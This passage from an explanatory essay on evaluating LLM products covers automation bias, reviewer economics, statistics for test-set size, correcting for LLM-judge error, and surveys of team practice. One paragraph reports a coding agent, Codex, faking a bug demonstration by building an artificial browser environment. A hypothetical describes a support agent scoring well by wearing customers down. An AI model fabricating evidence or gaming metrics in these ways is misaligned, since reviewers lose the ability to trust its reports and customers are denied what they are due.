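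*AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on spotting harms before development begins, likewise suggests that a team may not need to do anything about errors that are mild and easy to detect, as in creative tools. If a tool suggests a bad company motto, the user notices and asks for another. In effect, users test every output themselves, which takes only a few seconds.

How cheap is cheap enough? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a break-even figure for AI tools that save time but let more errors through:

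break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours, to fix. This formula is for deciding whether to use a tool, but it also shows that a team that says errors will waste little time needs to know roughly how often they happen, as well as how long each one takes to fix. Nobody has to count the errors in mottos, because even a high error rate would waste little time, but somebody does have to count the errors in refunds.

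Many errors also go unseen. If a support agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a coat, she may simply shop elsewhere, and the company will have no complaint to investigate.

As Raindrop argues, engineers can now repair a web product in minutes, and a team that keeps the previous version can restore it just as fast. But restoring the software doesn't recover money that an agent has paid out or unsend an email. A fast rollback also helps little if the team took a month to notice the fault. The problem can be worse for the most capable models, since a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

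Husain applies similar reasoning to how often a team should run a test. He would check a minor formatting preference occasionally or drop the test. But before every release, he would test whether a legal assistant reveals confidential information, even if the assistant had always passed and the test was expensive.

### A person checks every output

If a competent person reads everything the system produces before it takes effect, the system's errors should do little harm. Many products rely on this check, and it catches many errors. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

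However, people tend to accept what a machine suggests, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The product was a simulation and was wrong unusually often, so these numbers don't predict how accurate radiologists would be in a clinic, but they show that expertise only partly protects against automation bias.

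Other studies support the same conclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below baseline. According to the same review, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and explanations from the AI do not reliably help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found automation bias among physicians using an advanced language model.

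In these medical studies, people used AI advice to make their own decisions. *EduPanel* (2026) studied a task closer to a reviewer's job. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, but still caught only 55% of the ratings that were off by four points.

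A reviewer of a good AI product will see few errors. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison recalls that code from earlier agents mostly worked but needed very close attention, and that with GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 the agents began to do what he asked almost every time. Having fewer errors is much better for the user, but it makes the reviewer's job harder.

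*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though they knew the proportion beforehand. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Taking the majority vote of seven students increased the misses, because when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. The students were not experts and were not checking AI output, but researchers have also found that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare in radiology and airport baggage screening.

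Lijo's paper shows why even a perfectly rational reviewer might let errors through. Suppose that a share *q* of drafts contain an error, and that a reviewer needs *κ* minutes on average to find an error that is there. An error that escapes costs *c* minutes to deal with later, and one that she finds costs *R* minutes to repair. The checking time that minimises the total cost is then

V = κ ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

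If *q* is below *q₀*, checking costs more than it saves, and the reviewer should not check. In Lijo's example *κ* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q₀* is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% are wrong. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because she checks less as the model improves. A better model saves her time, but customers see fewer errors only once the model's own error rate drops below 0.85%.

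That assumes she knows the true error rate and cares about the full harm from a mistake, which often falls on someone else. If she thinks errors are rarer than they are, she will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each business brief. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This result matters to teams that use one model to check another, though it isn't evidence about people.

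The reviewer's evidence may also be false. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a video from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that seemed to show a feature working before a code change and failing after it. When he grew suspicious and tried to reproduce the bug himself, he discovered that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake it.

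A team that relies on review can measure how well it works by slipping known errors into the reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches. The planted errors may also keep her alert. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people labelled images, 20% of which were cancerous. They missed fewer of the cancerous images when half of the practice images, on which they got feedback, were cancerous. But a team that plants errors and counts the catches is formally evaluating its reviewer.

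### Police files and clinical notes

Some work meets so few of these conditions that light checking is hard to defend. The Police Records Access Project, a searchable database that opened to the public in August 2025, holds millions of pages from hundreds of agencies on police misconduct and use of force in California. *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025), by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a partner in the project, explains that the team used language models to extract key facts and sort documents into cases, under "continuous manual supervision". The models also flagged private information, such as civilians' addresses and medical details, so the project could withhold it.

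Nobody can check every output against millions of pages. If a model leaves an officer out of a summary, the reader sees a slightly shorter list and has no reason to suspect an omission. If it misses a home address, removing the page later doesn't undo the disclosure. The model's maker also can't settle the team's design choices, such as how to divide files that often run to hundreds of pages. *LLM-Powered Proactive Data Systems* (2025) warns that a model may make errors if it receives a whole file at once, and reports that splitting the file into meaningful parts can improve accuracy.

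Shankar helped develop *DocETL* (2024), a system for processing such documents, and its developers tested it on 227 of the police files. Engineers and journalists from the project defined misconduct in the prompts, and an LLM judge assessed the results. The researchers compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with a person's, and the two agreed 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the question.

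This is far more careful than a vibe check, but Husain's warning about agreement rates still applies. He said on Lenny's Podcast that if only 10% of outputs are wrong, a judge that passes everything will agree with a person 90% of the time. He and Shankar therefore want separate figures for how many bad outputs a judge passes and how many good ones it fails.

Clinical notes are a harder case, because a competent person does read each one. An "AI scribe" listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and approves. But *For the record* reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the doctor has to notice what is missing. Husain suggests that a tool for writing medical reports should first show doctors the facts it has extracted, with links to the sources. This makes a wrong dose much easier to catch, but it helps less with a missing allergy,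 because there is no link for a fact the tool left out.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot that added a formal evaluation to the routine approval of notes. In two months, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of these for omissions, invented content and two other kinds of error, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Routine approval improves individual notes without measuring how often the scribe makes dangerous mistakes. A clinic can estimate that rate from an assessment like this one, provided the doctors notice the omissions.

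### Three products compared

Three hypothetical new products are a coding helper that a team builds for itself, a shop's support agent that can issue refunds, and a note-writing tool that a group of doctors builds for its own clinic.

| Condition | Coding helper | Support agent | Clinical note writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's maker has tested the task | Largely | Partly, but without the shop's policies and tools | Partly, but without the clinic's consultations |
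| The team are expert users | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changes still have large, visible effects | Yes | At first | Yes |
| Mistakes are cheap, visible and reversible | Mostly | Some are | No |
| A person checks every output | Yes | No | Yes |

The note writer needs the most testing, even though it meets more of the conditions for lighter evaluation than the support agent does. Suppose it leaves a penicillin allergy out of one note in 300. The doctors use it all day and like it, and a test on 30 consultations shows that each version writes better notes than the last. Neither fact makes the omission less dangerous to the patient, and the doctor who signs the note is looking for a rare error of the kind that people find hardest to see. The clinic would do better to script many consultations with known allergies and doses and count how many of these details reach the note. It should also remove some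 facts from drafts, in a trial with no real patients, to learn how often its doctors notice.

The shop can change the support agent as well as its tests. It might let the agent answer questions about opening hours after a light check, and set a limit in code on the refunds the agent can pay without approval. The limit caps the cost of each mistaken refund, though many small ones could still add up. Asking an employee to approve every refund would be safer at first, but if nearly all of them are correct, she will probably start approving them without looking. The shop also needs to read a sample of conversations where the agent refused a refund, because customers who give up won't report the error.

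The coding helper is the best candidate for informal checks because its users can judge its work and discard a bad change before it reaches anyone else. But if the team later lets it alter the customer database without approval, a single mistake could destroy records that the company can't restore. The team would need to test the helper formally before granting that access, even though the engineers would be just as expert and the model just as well tested as before.

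## What statistics says about how much testing a decision needs

Anthropic tells teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, while Wei asks for at least 1,000. Both can be right, because the number of cases a team needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect and how serious a mistake would be. The statistical methods that relate these quantities long predate language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, who works at Anthropic, collected many of them for people who test models. He wanted researchers to treat an evaluation as an experiment rather than a contest for the highest score.

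The shop with the refund agent can serve as an example again. Its figures are invented to illustrate the formulas.

### The margin of error on a score

Suppose the agent passes 80 of 100 test cases. The shop wants to know how often it would succeed with customers in general, and a different 100 cases would probably have given a slightly different score. To estimate how different, Miller treats the cases as a random sample from a much larger population of possible requests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root of that is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true rate:

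standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, in each direction, from 72% to 88%. If the shop repeated the exercise many times with new cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A shop that had set 75% as its minimum could not yet be confident that the agent meets it.

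The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The shop would need 400 cases for a margin of ±4 points and 1,600 for ±2.

The formula is unreliable on small test sets. If the agent passes 20 cases out of 20, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the shop can be certain the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with smaller sets. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

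Not every test needs a margin of this kind. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in the first but not in the second, because only estimates of generalized accuracy have to allow for chance in which questions were included. A shop that wants to predict how customers will fare needs the wider margin. But if the agent used to handle a particular request every time and now fails it every time, the shop has found a regression and doesn't need a sample of requests to prove it.

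### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Now suppose the shop checks 50 conversations for leaks of another customer's address and finds none. If the true leak rate is f, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 50 clean conversations, the shop can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 6%. With 1,000 conversations a day, there could still be up to about 60 leaks a day.

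A team can also use the rule to work out how many cases it needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 500 conversations, it needs about 1,500 cases. The clinic whose note-writing tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of one note in 300 would need about 900 ordinary consultations. If one patient in ten has the allergy, the tool omits it from one in 30 allergic patients' notes, so 90 scripted consultations with allergic patients would be enough.

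The rule is much less useful against a determined attacker, because it assumes that future requests are random draws from the same population as the test cases. If the developer's testers fail in all 3,000 of their attempts, that does not show that the attacker's chance of success is below one in 1,000.

### Telling two versions apart

Teams more often want to know whether a change has made the product worse. A common standard allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none, and requires an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting a real difference of a given size.

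If each version gets its own n cases, both scores have sampling error and their variances add up. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, so if the pass rate moves from p₁ to p₂, the number of cases for each version is

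n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| The pass rate falls from 80% to | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 36 |
| 60% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,100 |
| 77% | about 2,900 |

The first row supports Anthropic's advice for prototypes, and the last row shows why a mature product needs a larger test set. With 50 cases for each version, the shop would notice a fall from 80% to 77% only about 6% of the time. Anthropic has found a drop of this size, 3%, in Claude Code.

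Running both versions on the same cases usually makes the test more efficient. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, explains that a case which both versions pass, or both fail, carries no information about which is better, so only the disagreements count. Suppose a new prompt turns 4% of all cases from passes into failures and 1% from failures into passes. In 100 cases, the shop would expect four losses and one gain. If the prompt made no difference overall, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss, and five tosses split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. In 430 cases, the shop would expect about 17 losses and four gains, and 21 tosses split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time.

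If b is the share of cases that get worse and c is the share that get better, the number of cases for the usual standard is

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

With b = 0.04 and c = 0.01, this comes to about 430 cases, compared with 2,900 for each version when the two are tested on different cases. The number is so much smaller because their results rarely differ. If 13% of cases got worse and 10% got better, the net fall would still be three points, but the shop would need about 2,000 cases.

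In practice the saving is often more modest. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by about half. Even with pairing, the models in 11 of the 40 comparisons were too close for the leaderboard to detect a difference reliably. Kotawala also warns that standard sample-size calculators are easy to misuse. In one example, a team needs 1,028 shared cases to compare pass rates of 65% and 60%, but someone who takes the unpaired answer from some popular calculators and adjusts it for pairing in the obvious way will get 515.

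Researchers also make claims that their tests are too small to support. In the video audit, tests with 200 questions could reliably detect only differences of 8 to 10 points, while the published improvements were between 1 and 5 points. According to the audit, a test of this size can detect smaller effects, but it will miss them more often than it finds them.

A team doesn't always need this standard of proof. If two prompts cost the same, neither can do serious harm and the team has to pick one, it may as well pick the one with the higher score. If each prompt is tested on a separate set of 50 cases and the true success rates are 80% and 77%, the team will choose the better prompt about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A wrong choice lowers the success rate by only three percentage points. But the team would be wrong to announce that the winning prompt was an improvement,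 or to make 20 such choices and assume that all the gains were real.

### Repeated attempts and related cases

An agent may pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). A customer who asks the shop for three refunds over a year may care more about the 42% than the 75%.

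This calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, but real agents tend to succeed much more often on some tasks than on others. In Cao and colleagues' τ-bench results, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of trials, which under this assumption would give four successes in a row on about 39% of the tasks. The actual figure was 58%, because the failures were concentrated on certain tasks. A team can't work out consistency from the average alone, so it has to run the same cases several times.

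Repeated runs also make the average more precise, up to a point. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part that comes from differences between cases and a part that comes from the agent's inconsistency within each case. With n cases and K runs of each:

variance of the score = (between + within / K) / n

Running each case more times reduces only the variance between runs of the same case. In Miller's example, where the cases range evenly from impossible to certain, running each case four times halves the total variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it. Spreading the same number of runs over four times as many cases would cut the variance to a quarter. Repetition therefore makes most sense when new cases are hard to write. Under similar assumptions, Miller calculates that running each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably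 detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Some variation in scores comes from rerunning the same question and some from differences between questions, and the balance depends on the task. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. The models were more consistent across runs of the same table problem, but their results varied more from one table problem to the next. Running each question more times would therefore help less with the table problems than with the logic questions.

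Inconsistency also weakens paired comparisons. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing every case, two runs of the same version will disagree on 32% of the cases, and these chance disagreements can hide the few that a new prompt caused. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce these disagreements, because the team would then be testing a model that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

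All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the shop takes ten real complaints and asks a language model to write ten variations of each. It now has 100 cases, but an agent that misunderstands one complaint will probably fail most of that complaint's variations. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school mathematics problems built from templates. The score's standard deviation from one draw to the next was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual 95% interval did not widen to match, and it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

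A standard correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 for the templates. If the shop's variations were just as similar, its 100 cases would be worth about 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.74), or 13 independent ones.

Sharing a source doesn't always matter this much. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Qiu calculates that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A team can estimate the correlation from its own earlier results. If it is high, finding an eleventh complaint will help more than writing another ten variations of the first.

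### When the judge makes mistakes

So far this section has assumed a perfect grader. An LLM judge may pass bad answers and fail good ones, and testing more answers won't make these errors cancel out. Correcting for them requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which Husain and Shankar also ask teams to measure. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails.

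Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and 60 of every 100 answers are really good. The judge passes 57 of the 60 good answers and 12 of the 40 bad ones, so the shop sees a pass rate of 69%. In general,

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

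With the shop's figures, (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on how good the product is. The shop's judge overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below about 86% and understates it for any agent above that. A perfect agent would score 95%. The judge also shrinks differences. If the true rate rises ten points, from 60% to 70%, the observed rate rises only 6.5 points, from 69% to 75.5%.

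People have to label some answers by hand to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a small sample of labels adds uncertainty. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 200 labelled answers, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw scores almost never did.

But a team that has paid for 200 human labels could also just use them as the test. Suppose the shop labels 100 good answers and 100 bad ones to measure its judge, then has the judge mark an unlimited number of others. The corrected estimate of 60% has a margin of about ±7 points. If the shop had dropped the judge and had people mark 200 randomly chosen answers instead, the margin would have been about the same, so the judge adds nothing to this one estimate.

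Lee and colleagues found that this can happen with real judges. They treated votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, as the correct verdicts. None of the seven judges was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels directly. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges, so newer models may do better. On another benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

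A judge is more useful when a team can measure its accuracy once and reuse the figures for every later version of its system. This works only if the judge errs at the same rates on each version. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's, where 0 means that the judge can't tell good answers from bad. When the values differ this much, correcting both models' scores with one set of figures can make the worse model appear better with high confidence.

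The same thing could happen to the shop. Suppose a new version of the agent writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge catches only 60% of them instead of 70%. If the true pass rate has fallen from 60% to 58%, the judge will pass about 72% of answers, and the old correction will adjust this to 64%. The shop will think the agent has improved by four points when it has actually become two points worse. Fiedler advises checking the judge on each model's answers before relying on a shared correction. This reduces the number of labels saved, but the shop could use fewer labels for small changes and more for a new model, whose mistakes may look quite different.

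### Whether the test is worth its cost

Sample-size formulas tell a team how to reach a standard of proof, but not whether the proof is worth buying. For that, it can compare the loss a test would prevent with the cost of the test and of its false alarms. If the shop would otherwise release the change, its expected gain from testing is

gain = P × D × L − (1 − P) × F × C − T

Here P is the chance that the change is bad, D is the chance that the test catches a bad change, and L is the loss if a bad change goes out. F is the chance that the test stops a good change, C is the cost of delaying a good change, and T is the cost of the test.

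Suppose one change in ten is bad, and a $5,000 test catches 80% of bad changes. The test also stops 5% of good changes, and each of these false alarms costs $20,000. If a bad change would lose $200,000, the test prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $16,000. False alarms cost 0.9 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $900 on average. After subtracting that and the $5,000 for the test, the expected gain is $10,100. If a bad change would lose only $20,000, the test prevents an expected loss of $1,600, so running it loses $4,300 on average. The test breaks even when a bad change would lose about $74,000.

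This puts a figure on the arguments for lighter evaluation. L is smaller when mistakes are easy to undo. P is smaller when expert users try the product all day or the model maker has tested the same task. If an informal check has already lowered the chance of a bad change from 10% to 5%, the gain from adding the formal test falls from $10,100 to about $2,000, even with $200,000 at stake. So a team can reasonably decide that its vibe checks are enough, even if it believes that formal tests work.

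However, most of the $5,000 may go toward building the test. If each later run costs $100, the test gains the shop about $600 per change even when only $20,000 is at stake, and it pays for itself by the ninth change. This is a better argument for a regression set than for an elaborate one-time study.

A team can also choose rates other than the customary 5% and 80%. For the shop, missing a bad change costs ten times as much as stopping a good one. With the same cases, it could stop changes on weaker evidence, catching about 90% of bad changes while stopping about 12% of good ones. Its gain would rise from $10,100 to about $10,800. A shop for which delays were very expensive should instead require stronger evidence before stopping a change.

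The inputs will be guesses, but rough guesses are often enough. With $200,000 at stake, the test is worth buying whenever the chance of a bad change is above about 4%, so a shop that puts the chance between 5% and 20% doesn't need a more exact figure. If a mistake could cost $10 million, even a one-in-a-thousand chance would justify the same test, provided it still caught 80% of such mistakes, which a general test of quality may not do. A shop that counts only its own losses will also test too little, because mistakes such as leaking a customer's address harm the customer more than the shop.

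The calculation assumes that the shop will act on the result. If it has promised to launch on Monday and will do so whatever the score, the test can't stop a bad change, so D is effectively zero. The test then has no value for the launch decision, though it may help the engineers decide what to fix after the launch.

### What more cases cannot fix

Adding test cases makes a score more precise, but it doesn't correct for a mix of cases that differs from real use. Suppose the agent handles 95% of simple refund requests and 60% of unusual ones. If nine in ten test cases are simple, it will score about 91.5%. If four in ten real customers have unusual requests, its true success rate will be 81%. With 100 test cases, the margin of error is about ±5 points, so the shop's estimated range already excludes the true rate. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about half a point, which makes the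 shop more confident in an estimate that is still about 10.5 points too high.

A team that knows the real mix of requests can correct for this by weighting each kind by how common it is. But no formula can use the team's existing cases to estimate a pass rate for requests nobody thought to include. The shop may learn more from a few dozen recent conversations chosen at random from its logs than from thousands of cases its engineers made up.

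A test can also measure the wrong quality. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating a test pushes evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score, which may be only a proxy for what they care about. The shop could count how many conversations end without the customer asking for a human, but an agent that wears people down until they give up would score well. Checking the scores against human judgements, as the Network advises, works only if the people are judging the right thing. If the shop asks them whether each reply was polite, they may agree with the judge every time even though customers aren't getting their refunds.

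NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance for public comment in January 2026, accepts similar limits. It says such evaluations can't meet every objective, although they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. These organisations are also the most likely to borrow a ready-made test. Before paying to run it on another thousand cases, the shop could ask its refund staff to read 20 cases that the agent passed and say whether the customers got what they were due under the policy.

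## What interviews and surveys show about teams' practice

Sample-size formulas help only teams that have stored test cases, and many teams have none. Developers who defend vibe checks often say that nearly everyone relies on them. That claim used to be mostly a guess, but surveys of about 3,000 practitioners now give rough figures, and interviews show what teams do with test results.

### How common each practice is

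For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents that already had users, 14 in full production and six in pilots, between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one built a benchmark from scratch with experts' answers, and four put theirs together from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

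The researchers also received 306 responses to an online survey, 86 of them about agents in production or pilots. Every question was optional, and only 31 of these 86 people answered the one about evaluation. Of the 31, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules, such as a syntax check.

In their abstract, Pan and colleagues write that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but their survey didn't ask which method people depended on most. It asked them to tick every method "currently integrated into your system" that gave them confidence in its output. A team with a thousand automated tests and one part-time reviewer would tick human checking too. The list also mixed tests during development with checks on live output, so a product whose users verify its citations would count as having human evaluation. Only 31 people answered, and even if they were a random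 sample, the 95% Wilson interval around 74% would run from 57% to 86%.

Larger surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. LangChain, which sells evaluation tools and software for building agents, ran a public survey from 18 November to 2 December 2025 and received 1,340 responses. In *State of Agent Engineering*, LangChain reports that 52.4% of respondents ran offline evaluations on test sets, 37.3% ran online evaluations and 29.5% did not evaluate at all. Among the 57.3% who had agents in production, 22.8% did not evaluate. Observing agents was far more common than testing them, and about 89% of respondents had some way to do it.

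The most recent figures come from *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), an annual survey by an investor at the firm Amplify, run in 2026 with the software companies Notion and Vercel. It received 1,048 responses, about 68% from people at organisations with fewer than 100 staff. The most common evaluation methods in the results Yaron presented in July 2026 were manual review and vibe checks (61%), human preference feedback (45%) and LLM judges (41%). Only 27% used "golden datasets" or test sets, and 11% reported no formal evaluation process. Her slides don't include the number of respondents who answered this question.

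In an older study of a single company, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. Of the 332 who replied (fewer than 3%), 182 went on to the questions about language models, and each percentage here is a share of those who answered that question. Manual effort was a familiar burden to 76.6%. About half (50.6%) had tried LLM judges, 36.7% had tried A/B tests and 29.6% had tried running offline tests automatically on a schedule. The researchers call the last three figures "adoption" rates, but they include people who tried a method and did not find it useful.

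In the Microsoft figures, 76.6% is the share of people who reported any manual effort, and 36.3% is the share who agreed that proper or consistent evaluation was lacking. Van der Maden and colleagues have since misreported both, writing that teams there spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

| Survey | Respondents | Human checking | LLM judges | Stored test cases |
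|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, published 2024 | Up to 182 | 76.6% | 50.6% | 29.6%, in scheduled automatic runs |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 31 | 74% | 52% | Not in the survey; 5 of 20 interviewed teams |
| LangChain, late 2025 | Up to 1,340 | 59.8% of those who evaluate | 53.3% of those who evaluate | 52.4% |
| Yaron, 2026 | Up to 1,048 | 61% | 41% | 27% |

Human checking is more common than LLM judges in all four surveys. The figures for stored test cases differ most, and the wording of the questions may explain much of this. A respondent could count ten saved prompts as an offline evaluation on a test set, while "golden dataset" suggests expert-approved ideal answers. LangChain's survey also reached many people who build agents with its software, and they may be more likely than others to have seen the company's advice on testing.

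In Yaron's survey, the same respondents answered differently depending on the wording. Only 11% said they had no formal evaluation process, but when asked which parts of their technology they had built or bought, 29% said they didn't have evals. Some respondents probably regard their manual checks as a process but not as evals. Shankar and Goyal relied on the same ambiguity when they said that every successful team evaluates.

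In Yaron's survey, 61% chose an option that covers both a quick look at a few answers and a careful weekly review of fifty, so it is an exaggeration to say that nearly everyone relies on vibe checks. It would be a bigger exaggeration to say that all serious teams have test sets, since 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had deployed an agent to users without one.

These figures mostly concern product quality. Safety checks were less optional at Microsoft, where every team needed approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before releasing a feature built on a language model, and again after a major change such as a new model. Even so, only 55.9% of survey respondents reported safety evaluations and 48% reported red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Specialist colleagues did much of this work, so a product may have been checked even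 if a respondent didn't report checking it. Smaller companies may have no such specialists, and only 15% of Yaron's respondents chose red teaming or adversarial testing.

### How teams check by hand

Surveys can show how common vibe checks are but give little detail about what they involve. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners for 45 to 60 minutes each between February and May 2025. The practitioners' products included a tool for clinical records, a legal research system and a creative writing assistant. Most built on other companies' models, and the researchers were especially interested in people without a dedicated evaluation team.

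The researchers grouped what the 19 participants told them into ten practices. Four are ways of carrying out an evaluation: 17 participants collected user feedback, 15 consulted experts, 13 used some kind of automated test and 12 did vibe checks. Three concern the design of an evaluation: 14 participants turned vague ideas such as "engaging" into criteria, 14 described how they chose metrics, and 11 were trying to make improvised checks reusable. The other three are organizational: 13 held discussions to agree on what they were evaluating, ten had to argue for time and money, and six documented their methods for later use.

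The figure of 13 for automated tests is generous because it includes people who looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model. Only three of the 19 were using LLM judges, while nine of the 12 Microsoft product teams in Nahar and colleagues' earlier interviews used them somewhere. Microsoft had internal frameworks for building such judges, so whether a team uses them may depend more on its resources than on the year it was interviewed.

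Of the 12 participants who did vibe checks, only three could explain at all clearly what they did. Some called it a gut feeling. But the designer of the writing assistant described a much more orderly method. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each reply sounded like that character, scored it, and recorded the scores in a very large spreadsheet. She still called the result "vibes", though her method was close to a formal evaluation with a human grader.

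Another participant, who builds tools for law enforcement, improved his formal evaluation by first using vibe checks to decide what to test. He tried prompts by hand to get a feel for the model, then generated many more answers with different models and settings and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

User feedback also varied in how informative it was. Many products had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a participant working on legal research said he could not tell from a thumbs-down which of several specific things had gone wrong. Teams could learn more by watching people use a product. One participant asked drivers to think aloud while they tried a voice system. When the system did something only roughly related to a driver's request, the engineers saw a bug, but the driver was delighted and said it had done just what he wanted.

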